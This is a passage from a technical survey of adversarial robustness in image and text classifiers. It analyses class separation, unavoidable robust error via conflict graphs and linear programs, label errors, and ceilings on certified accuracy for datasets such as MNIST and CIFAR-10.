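The smallest distance between classes in a sample is also only an upper limit on the smallest distance in the population, since further examples can reduce it but not increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the population, but they expect close pairs to be rare. The test images give a rough idea of how rare. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 (twice the usual radius) of a differently labeled training image. If new images come from the same source, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 0.03 percent of them are that close to one. This estimate leaves out clashes between new images, and a much larger collection would contain more similar images with different labels, such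 as dogs that look like cats.

A population can have no separation between classes while practically every finite sample from it has some. Yang and colleagues discuss an example that Tsipras and colleagues constructed to show that robustness and accuracy can be incompatible. Most of its features follow bell curves, centered at one value for the first class and at the negative of that value for the second. These curves extend forever in both directions, so any input could belong to either class. But two sampled inputs practically never coincide, so the classes in a finite sample are almost always separated by a positive distance.

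### The same images under another distance

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys 77 papers on how data affect robustness. It finds that a large distance between classes helps, but that there is no standard way to measure that distance on a concrete dataset.

The choice of norm can change which of two pairs of images is closer. If two images of 28 by 28 pixels differ by 0.2 in every pixel, their distance is 0.2 in the maximum norm and 5.6 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences). Two images that differ only in one pixel, by 1, are at distance 1 in both norms. A separation measured in one norm therefore does not generally justify a radius in another. However, a separation in the maximum norm also holds in the Euclidean norm, because the Euclidean distance is never smaller than the maximum-norm distance. The MNIST measurement thus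 also rules out clashes between training images for Euclidean radii up to 0.368.

Robustness radii in the maximum norm also have an upper limit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a uniformly gray image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image. So if a dataset contains two different labels, any radius of 0.5 or more requires the gray image to have both, however distinct the classes look.

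Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the distances between images while keeping the images recognizable. They rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, which puts any two different images at distance 1. Every radius below 0.5 is then consistent unless rounding makes two differently labeled images identical. A training method that also proves robustness failed on 3.0 percent of the rounded test images, compared with 37.7 percent of the originals. On CIFAR-10, pushing pixel values toward 0 and 1 raised accuracy under attack from 43.2 to 79.7 percent at a radius of 8/255, while ordinary networks stayed almost as accurate.

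The original MNIST was not contradictory in this comparison, because its separation of 0.737 leaves room even for the radius of 0.3 that Ding and colleagues used in their MNIST attacks. The robust function was just harder to learn. Greater distance between classes doesn't fully explain the difference in difficulty. When they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until the classes were only as far apart, by their measure, as in a smoothed version, robustness still differed: 91.3 percent for the smoothed digits, 94.6 percent for the originals and 98.6 percent for the rounded ones.

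### Sentences with opposite meanings

Robustness rules for text usually apply to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Sentences with similar meanings are supposed to get nearby embeddings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which contradict each other but share a topic and almost all their words.

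*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98. For embeddings scaled to length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.28 and 0.20. A ball around the unchanged sentence that is wide enough to include the paraphrase therefore also includes the negated sentence. If negation changes the correct label, a robustness rule that requires the same label throughout the ball contradicts the negated sentence's correct label.

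A robustness radius large enough to cover a sentence's paraphrases often also covers its reversal. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared reversals of a sentence's meaning with complete restatements of it. The restatement moved the embedding farther in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Much of this difference arises because people reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it in new words. With word overlap balanced, the reversal moved the embedding farther in 29 of 36 comparisons, so embeddings do reflect negation. In a vision-language model, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved a phrase's embedding by 31 percent of the embedding's length. A radius below half that distance would keep the regions around the phrase and its negation separate, but would exclude every paraphrase that moves the embedding farther than the radius.

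Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found this trade-off in a dataset of questions, some of which a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is a machine. They first drew a cube around the embedding of each question that calls for disclosure. Cubes extending 0.005 in each direction contained only 2 percent of the reworded questions. Cubes extending 0.05 contained 38 percent, but a verifier could prove fewer than 2 percent of those cubes robust. Boxes fitted around a question and its rewordings did better, especially after training on them.

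Casadio and colleagues then looked for sentences of the other class inside the verified boxes. For the worst network, they found them in three of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09 percent. One such sentence, "You a chump," was in a box for questions about being a machine. They found none on a dataset of medical queries.

The 0.09 percent is probably too low. The verifier had proved only about 740 of the 3,400 boxes, so the rate among proved boxes is nearer 0.4 percent. The count also leaves out any stray sentence that the network classifies correctly, because the verifier cannot prove a box that contains one. And the search could find only sentences that the researchers had collected or generated. One annotator judged that 20 percent of a sample of rewordings written by a language model no longer had the right label, and another judged that 24 percent didn't, although the two often disagreed about which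 ones.

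## The least error any classifier must make when radii overlap

A dataset's separation depends only on its closest pair of differently labeled examples, so it shows whether robustness rules contradict each other, but not how many errors the contradictions force. Because one SVHN image appears both as a 1 and as a 5, no classifier can satisfy the rules for all 73,257 training images at any radius. Yet a classifier that ignores one of the two labels gets only one example wrong.

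A classifier's robust error is the share of examples for which it predicts a wrong class somewhere within the example's radius, including at the example itself. If the radii of examples with different labels overlap, every classifier has some robust error, and the lowest possible value is the unavoidable error.

### Two classes: the conflict graph

The conflict graph has a node for every example and an edge between any two differently labeled examples whose balls overlap. If every ball has radius r, these are the differently labeled pairs at most 2r apart. No classifier can output the right label throughout both balls of such a pair, so it must err somewhere in at least one of them. If we remove enough examples that no edges remain, the remaining balls overlap only where their labels agree, and a function can output the right label throughout each of them. The minimum error is therefore the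 size of the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge (a minimum vertex cover), divided by the number of examples.

Take six examples on a line, each with a radius of 2:

| Example | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | A3 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

Balls overlap when two examples are at most 4 apart, which gives the four edges A1–B1, B1–A2, A2–B2 and B2–A3. Five of the six examples conflict with at least one other, but accepting errors on B1 and B2 removes all four edges. One error would not be enough, because A1–B1 and A2–B2 have no example in common and each requires at least one. The unavoidable error is therefore 2/6, or one third.

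A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. In any graph, a cover needs at least as many nodes as the largest matching has edges. By König's theorem, the smallest cover has exactly that many nodes if the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two groups and every edge runs between the groups. A conflict graph for two classes is always bipartite. Fast algorithms can find the largest matching, and that matching proves that no classifier can do better.

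As with two examples, a classifier that gives up B1 and B2 can still classify them correctly. It can output B at 3 and 10, but not throughout the balls around them.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) analyzes two-class classifiers that output probabilities. For each example, let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the correct label anywhere in the example's ball. If two examples conflict, their balls share an input. The probabilities of the two classes at that input add up to 1, so the two values of q add up to at most 1. The paper also proves that if values between 0 and 1 obey this limit for every conflicting pair, some classifier achieves them.

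With two classes, splitting probability between labels doesn't lower the minimum error, since some optimal solution always has every q equal to 0 or 1. Splitting does help under cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimize in training, which is −log q for each example. For two conflicting examples of equal weight, the best choice is q = 1/2 for both, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Setting q = 1 for one would force q = 0 for the other and make the loss infinite.

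### Three or more classes: the conflict hypergraph

Three balls with three different labels may share an input, or they may overlap only in pairs. A graph can't distinguish these cases, so Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, use a hypergraph, in which an edge can join more than two nodes. A hyperedge is any set of examples from different classes whose balls all share an input. (A single example counts as one too.) They then solve a linear program:

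maximize p·q, subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

Here p lists the example weights, which sum to 1, and q lists the probabilities defined above. The matrix B has one row per hyperedge and one column per example, with a 1 where the example belongs to the hyperedge and a 0 elsewhere. Each row therefore limits the sum of the q values in one hyperedge to at most 1. The maximum is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach, and the unavoidable error is 1 minus this maximum.

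The constraints are necessary because the class probabilities at a shared input add up to 1. They are also sufficient, because we can build a classifier from any q that satisfies them. At each input, the classifier gives each class the largest q among the examples of that class whose balls contain the input. The examples that supply these values have different labels and share an input, so they form a hyperedge and their values add up to at most 1. The leftover probability can go to any class.

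Suppose there are three examples from three classes, each with weight 1/3.

- If the balls overlap only in pairs, the constraints are q1 + q2 ≤ 1, q1 + q3 ≤ 1 and q2 + q3 ≤ 1. Adding them gives q1 + q2 + q3 ≤ 3/2, so the accuracy is at most 1/2. Setting every q to 1/2 reaches it: in each overlap, the classifier tosses a coin between the two classes involved.
- If all three balls share an input, then q1 + q2 + q3 ≤ 1, and the accuracy is at most 1/3. Always predicting the same class reaches it.

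Dai and colleagues call the corresponding formulas for this example losses, but their own program shows that they are accuracies. This makes no difference in the first case, where both are 1/2. In the second, the unavoidable error is 2/3 rather than 1/3. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim independently found the same example in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2023). Their method, based on the most efficient way to move probability from one place to another, also covers continuous distributions.

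Whether balls that overlap in pairs also share a common point depends on the distance measure. If three examples form a triangle with sides of length 2, their Euclidean balls overlap in pairs from a radius of 1, but all three share a point only from a radius of 2/√3, or about 1.155. In general, Euclidean balls of equal radius share a point exactly when some ball of that radius contains all their centers. Dai and colleagues use this condition to test for hyperedges. In the maximum norm, balls are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point.

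### Why deterministic classifiers are harder to analyze

The coin-tossing classifier reaches an accuracy of 1/2 on the triangle because it is right half the time on each example, whatever input an attacker chooses. It doesn't satisfy any of the three robustness rules. A deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can classify only one of the three examples correctly under attack, for an accuracy of 1/3. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) also reports that randomization can significantly reduce the lowest possible error when there are several classes. The linear program's error is therefore a lower limit that an ordinary deterministic network may be unable to reach.

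For a deterministic classifier, every q must be 0 or 1, so finding the exact minimum error means finding the heaviest set of examples with no edge between any two of them, which is NP-hard for general graphs. Two-class problems avoid this difficulty because labels must alternate around any ring in the graph, so every ring has even length. With a third class, five examples labeled A, B, A, B and C can form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can classify at most two of the five correctly, while a randomized one can reach an accuracy of one half by setting every q to 1/2. Such a ring is possible even with boxes in the plane, so randomization can help in the maximum norm too.

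The linear program avoids this obstacle but can become enormous. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so about 10³⁷ sets of images could be hyperedges. Dai and colleagues therefore bound the answer from above and below.

A truncated program gives a lower bound on the error by leaving out hyperedges with more members than a set limit of two, three or four. Removing constraints can only raise the computed maximum accuracy, so the computed error never exceeds the true minimum. For three balls that share an input, keeping only the pairs would give an error of 1/2 instead of the true 2/3.

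The upper bound generalizes the Caro-Wei theorem. If we put the examples in random order and keep each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with, no two kept examples conflict, and an example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). The average number kept is the sum of these probabilities, and some conflict-free set must be at least that large. For the six examples on the line, the average is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 3, so a classifier can keep at least three, and the true maximum is four. Dai and colleagues sharpen the bound by using the solution of the truncated program to favor promising examples in the random order.

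On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean radius of 4, the program with only pairs took about three minutes. Adding triples took almost three hours, and adding sets of four did not finish within a day. These larger sets rarely changed the bound. At a radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four, none of which changed it. A triple can change the bound only if the pairs alone would let its three q values total more than 1, as they do when all three are 1/2. If the pairs already push two of the values to 0, the triple's constraint holds automatically. In the three-class problems, triples made a visible difference only once the error exceeded about 0.4.

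*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the exact program to cross-entropy and other losses. On 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, leaving out the larger sets again made little difference at small radii. In the maximum norm, the lowest possible loss rose in steps as the radius grew, because the distances between images cluster around certain values.

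### Unavoidable and actual error on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, Dai and colleagues computed the exact unavoidable error for Euclidean radii:

| Radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
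| 4 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The minimum error rises steeply once the radius reaches half the typical distance to the nearest image of another class. For an MNIST 1, that distance averages 4.33. At a radius of 3.5, no classifier can be robustly correct on more than 74 percent of these training images, so a network that reached 70 percent could gain little from further training.

The unavoidable error was also higher on the full training set than on 1,000 images per digit. As with separation, a small sample can make a specification look more achievable than it is for the population. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on artificial data with bell-shaped classes, where they could compute the population's lowest loss exactly. The gap between the sample's lowest loss and the population's widened with the number of dimensions.

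CIFAR-10 images are farther apart. The average distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class. The lowest possible loss stayed at zero up to a radius of about 3 for MNIST and about 4 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 4 is large enough for all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 0.07 at once, on a scale from 0 to 1.

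Trained networks do much worse than these limits. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. At a radius where the unavoidable error was close to 0, the network's robust error was about 0.6, compared with 0.667 for always answering "plane". They measured the network's error with an attack, so the true error may be higher. Larger networks helped only at radius 1, the smallest they tried.

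This comparison uses the same training images for the network and the limit, so the difference between a sample and the population cannot explain the gap. Poor generalization cannot explain it either, because the network did not learn to satisfy the rules even on its training images.

Provably robust networks also fall well short. Dai and colleagues looked up the best published results as of 2023:

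| Dataset | Radius | Lowest error of a provably robust network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% |

They give the unavoidable error as 0 in all four cases. For MNIST at a radius of 2, this figure must be rounded, since the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone force errors on 0.45 percent of their training images, but that is still far below 44 percent. These networks' errors include images on which the network may be robust but the verifier could not prove it. At commonly used radii, contradictions between labels and robustness rules explain almost none of the shortfall on these two datasets. The shortfall must come from the architecture, the training, the proof method or generalization from training images to new ones.

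At larger radii, most of a classifier's loss can be unavoidable. Bhagoji and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, at a Euclidean radius of 4.6. Its cross-entropy on the training images was 0.349, and no classifier could have got below 0.305. When they replaced the plain labels with probabilities based on the optimal solution, which reflect the conflict, the loss fell to 0.326, removing about half of the avoidable part. The gap between the network and the optimum was much larger for robust error than for cross-entropy, so a network can come close to the best possible loss and still make many more errors than necessary.

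### Deleting the conflicting examples before training

If a classifier must err on some examples anyway, an engineer can remove them from the training data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call this adversarial pruning. It deletes the fewest examples needed to leave no conflicts at a chosen radius, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. For two classes, a matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but repeatedly picking a conflict and deleting both examples until none remain deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. On the six-point line, this method might pick A1–B1 and then A2–B2, deleting four examples instead of two.

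Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets, using the maximum norm. For the image datasets, they first compressed each image to 25 numbers, so the radii below can't be compared to changes in pixel values. The results are for a nearest-neighbor classifier. The last column gives the average distance from a correctly classified test image to the closest input that the classifier gives the other label.

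| Task | Pruning radius | Training images kept | Test accuracy | Distance to the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | no pruning | 13,007 | 97.5% | 0.070 |
| | 0.1 | 13,004 | 97.5% | 0.072 |
| | 0.3 | 11,128 | 96.5% | 0.097 |
| | 0.5 | 6,783 | 81.0% | 0.118 |
| T-shirts and shirts | no pruning | 12,000 | 80.0% | 0.029 |
| | 0.1 | 11,509 | 82.0% | 0.031 |
| | 0.3 | 7,348 | 76.5% | 0.075 |
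| | 0.5 | 6,000 | 49.5% | not reported |

Because these are two-class problems, the share of deleted images equals the unavoidable error on the training set. At a radius of 0.3, this error is 14 percent for the digits and 39 percent for the shirts. At 0.5, resolving the shirt conflicts with the fewest deletions means deleting one class entirely, which leaves a classifier that always gives the same answer.

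Pruning at 0.3 increased the average distance to the other label by factors of 1.04 to 4.69 across all nine datasets and all four kinds of classifier tested. But a larger distance can also mean that the classifier has become less useful. The largest increase came from diabetes records, where pruning removed a third of the training examples and accuracy fell from 69.5 to 66.0 percent. In another test on the same data, a classifier that gave every patient the same answer also scored 66.0 percent.

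The average distances for the image tasks are also far below the pruning radius. One reason is that the test images were not in the training set. Another is that the classifier used Euclidean distance to find neighbors, while pruning separated the images in the maximum norm, so the robustness proof from the previous section doesn't apply even to the training images that remained.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that when pruning and nearest-neighbor classification use the same distance, the combined method approaches the highest possible robust accuracy as the number of examples grows, at any radius slightly below the pruning radius. The classifier it approaches may differ from the one with the highest ordinary accuracy. For example, if the more likely label switches back and forth over distances shorter than the radius, always choosing the more likely label gives a robust accuracy of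 zero, while a constant classifier gets about half the examples robustly right. In a test on two noisy, interlocking crescents of points, pruning with nearest neighbors approached a robust accuracy of 80 percent. Pruning with a histogram classifier, which the theorem doesn't cover, reached 70 percent.

Deleting conflicting examples did not help a neural network in the one test that Dai and colleagues report. They removed the CIFAR-10 training images that even the optimal classifier could not get fully right at a radius of 3, and trained the network on the rest. Its robust error on all the training images, including the deleted ones, was 0.64, compared with 0.57 when it was trained on all of them.

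## Mislabeled and ambiguous examples

The previous section counted errors as if all the dataset's labels were correct. Some labels are wrong, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat, and an engineer has to correct them. Other inputs have no single right label, such as a photograph that could show either animal, so the engineer has to allow more than one answer. Sometimes the label is right but the robustness radius has to be reduced, because a change within it turns the cat into a dog.

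Yang and colleagues found an SVHN image labeled both 1 and 5, and three pairs of duplicate images with different labels in Restricted ImageNet. We can't tell from the conflict alone why the labels differ. One of the SVHN labels may be a mistake, or the image may show parts of two neighboring digits on the same house.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label on an image without a duplicate usually doesn't make the specification contradictory. Suppose a cat in CIFAR-10 is labeled "dog". At a radius of 8/255, the robustness rule requires the classifier to output "dog" for every input within that distance of the cat image. Some function can do this and still match the other labels, because the nearest image with a different label is far outside that radius.

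Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They estimate that at least 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong on average, and about 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set. They confirmed 54 errors among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 15 in MNIST's test set. CIFAR-10 passes the separation test despite its 54 errors, so the test does not detect them. The errors have little direct effect on scores, since a network that gave the true class throughout every ball would still score about 99.5 percent.

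They found the errors with confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang had developed in *Confident Learning* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and let it predict class probabilities for the rest. Rotate the parts until every example has predictions from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
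3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class.
4. Flag the example if the likely true class differs from its label.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, because the classifier is generally more confident about cats. An image labeled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 is flagged. An image labeled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.8 is not, because 0.8 is below the cat threshold. Comparing each label with the classifier's top choice would have flagged both.

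A flagged example may still be labeled correctly. Northcutt and colleagues showed flagged examples to paid reviewers, who confirmed about half of them as errors on average across the datasets. In CIFAR-10 they confirmed 54 of 275, so deleting every flagged image would have removed 221 acceptable ones. The confirmed errors include unclear images as well as plain mistakes, because an example counted as an error whenever most reviewers did not support its label. The method also misses a wrong label if the classifier makes the same mistake, so the published error rates are minimums.

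### What happens when a network fits wrong labels

Large networks can fit every wrong label in their training data and still classify new images well. But Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2020) that such networks can be very easy to attack.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally common clusters, any two inputs in the same cluster are within the robustness radius of each other, and one percent of labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A training set of 100,000 examples then has about 1,000 in each cluster, about ten of them mislabeled. The chance that a given cluster has no wrong label is less than 1 in 20,000. A network that fits all the training labels therefore makes a mistake in practically every cluster. Every input in such a cluster is within the radius of that mistake, so the network's robust error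 is close to 100 percent. Its ordinary error can still be close to zero, because the mistakes may occupy tiny regions around the mislabeled examples.

More data makes this worse, since wrong labels then appear in clusters that had none. In such a cluster, the robustness rules around the correctly labeled examples contradict the wrong labels, so a network cannot satisfy both. Sanyal and colleagues found that robustly trained networks leave some mislabeled MNIST and CIFAR images unfitted. They also found that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

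Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, extended the theory to arbitrary data distributions. They proved that random label errors do nearly as much harm as the same share placed by an adversary. They also found evidence that typical human errors do less harm, so experiments with randomly flipped labels probably exaggerate the damage in real datasets. Xiong and colleagues also list label noise among the properties of data that affect robustness.

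The counting argument doesn't carry over directly to CIFAR-10, because no test image there has a differently labeled training image within a radius of 8/255. A wrong training label can therefore do harm only if the network's mistake spreads well beyond the mislabeled image. That may well happen, since Paleka and Sanyal argue that the kinds of functions a learning method favors can amplify the effect of label noise.

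### Images that people label differently

Suppose that 70 percent of the photographs that look exactly like a given one show cats, and 30 percent show dogs. The best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30 percent of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = average over x of (1 − the highest probability of any class given x)

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) give the example of an ambiguous picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. They argue that some ambiguity is inevitable because taking and compressing a photograph loses information. As evidence, they cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 in which more than a third of the images received more than one label.

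That figure is easy to overinterpret. For *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked about 50 people to label each image. Even if every image were clear, and people clicked the wrong button only once in a hundred times, about 40 percent of the images would have at least one stray label.

Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 3.1 to 5.2 percent. Even the lower figure looks too high for CIFAR-10, because it would cap ordinary accuracy on new images at 96.9 percent, and ordinary networks get more than 99 percent of the test images right. Human disagreement is different from the Bayes error of the dataset's labels. People can disagree about what a blurry photograph shows even when its label is predictable, perhaps because whoever assigned the label followed a consistent habit.

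### Perturbations that change the right answer

A robustness rule assumes that every input in the ball around an example should have the same label as the example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes people see a different class. Once the ball's radius reaches ε*(x), the rule requires the original class for an image that people see as a different class.

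Keeping the radius below ε*(x) avoids this conflict, but then the rule doesn't cover larger changes that are harmless. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch recognizable. A radius of 19 requires a network to give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label, while a smaller radius allows the noise to change the label. A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. A perfect measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so copying the label of the nearest example would never fail.

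To see how often real radii are too large, they altered MNIST digits. For each test image, their program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then moved the test image toward that match within the allowed radius. They also altered some images by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70 percent of the human labelers agreed on a new digit.

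| Maximum change per pixel | Method | Images that became another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

A radius of 0.3 passes the separation test for MNIST. But for at least a fifth of the sampled digits, some altered image within that radius looks like a different digit to people. The test doesn't detect these altered images because it compares only images in the dataset.

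Tramèr and colleagues then tried the altered images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at a radius of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60 percent of the automatically altered images and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The rule requires the network to keep its original answer, so when 37 or 88 percent of the images have become other digits, it can agree with people on at most 63 or 12 percent. The certificate is correct, but the network misclassifies these images because it follows the rule. Even networks trained to be robust at radii below 0.1 missed more of these changes than undefended networks did.

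In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255. They attacked their best network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and showed the resulting images to people in a small study. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 percent of attacked images, including one of a horse that no longer looked like a horse. Attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks do, so the choice of network affects this estimate.

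They also estimated the limit in a second way. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. The full formula also accounts for the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90 percent. Unless training methods improve, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available at the time.

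The two estimates agree, but one is a long extrapolation and the other comes from a small study. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but whether they are right depends on what counts as correct. Under the benchmark, a network must give the original label throughout each ball, and the network that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the test set nearly did so. If a network must also agree with people about the altered horse, their judgment adds another label inside the ball, and the two requirements contradict each other.

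### A ceiling from blurred class distributions

Zhang and Sun propose a much lower limit. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the radius in the human study.

Zhang and Sun start from the fact that a robustness rule gives each example's label to all its neighbors, the points in a ball around it. Spreading every label evenly over its ball blurs the whole distribution (mathematically, it convolves each class's distribution with the ball). This blurring can mix classes that did not overlap before, and Zhang and Sun proved that it never lowers the Bayes error.

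Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, with A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and B from 1 to 2. The Bayes error is zero. Blurring the classes with a radius of 0.1 makes them overlap between 0.9 and 1.1, which raises the Bayes error to 2.5 percent. This is a valid lower limit on robust error, because a classifier that is right throughout a ball is also right at a random point in it. The true minimum is higher, at 10 percent, because any classifier that switches from A to B at 1 fails on everything within 0.1 of the switch, and switching elsewhere is no better. The two figures differ because the blur averages over the ball, as probabilistic robustness does, while a robustness rule must hold at every point in it.

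Zhang and Sun therefore use a stricter calculation for their ceiling:

1. Estimate the distribution of each class and blur it.
2. Find the most likely class at each input after blurring.
3. Count as lost all the blurred probability within one radius of an input where a different class is most likely.
4. Elsewhere, count as lost the probability of all classes but the most likely one.

On the line, this gives exactly the right answer, 10 percent. The calculation also worked well on Moons, an artificial dataset with a known distribution, where it gave a ceiling of 85.72 percent at a radius of 0.15 and a trained network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24 percent.

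The calculation doesn't give a reliable ceiling in general, though. If class B started at 1.22, the classes would be more than two radii apart, and a classifier that switches at 1.11 would be perfectly accurate and robust. But after blurring, the other class ends at 1.1 and class B begins at 1.12, so some of each class's probability lies within 0.1 of the other, and the calculation gives an unavoidable error of 1.6 percent. It in effect applies the radius twice, once in the blur and once in step 3, which produces false losses when the gap between classes is between two and three radii.

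For CIFAR-10, that flaw matters less than the first step, because nobody knows the distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every image of a class and averages the bumps. The result depends on how wide the bumps are. Narrow bumps around well-separated images hardly overlap, so the ceiling is near 100 percent. Wide bumps overlap even without a robustness requirement, which lowers the ceiling. With only a few thousand images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the data reveal little about what lies between the images.

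The separation of the CIFAR-10 images points strongly to the narrow bumps. It is about 27 times the radius of 2/255, so the unavoidable error on the training images is zero. The ceiling can apply only to new images, and it would mean an unavoidable error of about a third on those.

Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection from separation and answer that ambiguity exists regardless, citing the human labels. But even by their own estimate of the ordinary Bayes error, such ambiguity could account for only a few points of the 32.5 percent. They attribute the difference between the two figures to the demand for robustness. However, they computed the ordinary Bayes error by another method, without density estimates, which may explain some or all of the difference.

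### Current networks compared with the ceiling

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. A ceiling derived from the data applies to the true value, so one network with a certified accuracy above 67.49 percent at 2/255 would refute that ceiling.

No network in the recent comparisons has reached that level. Zhang and Sun gave the best result in 2023 as 62.84 percent. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reached an average of 64.43 percent over six training runs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 65.08 percent, the highest in their comparison. Both papers compare only methods that give deterministic proofs. In each case, a student network learned from an adversarially trained teacher,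 while an additional loss kept the student's interval bounds tight enough for a verifier.

The evidence at 8/255 comes from larger networks. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in April 2026, with 73.71 percent accuracy under attack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher 74.97 percent for a vision transformer that is not on that leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

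| Network | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Melis and colleagues, teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| De Palma, student | 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| De Palma, teacher | 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (first 500 images) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |
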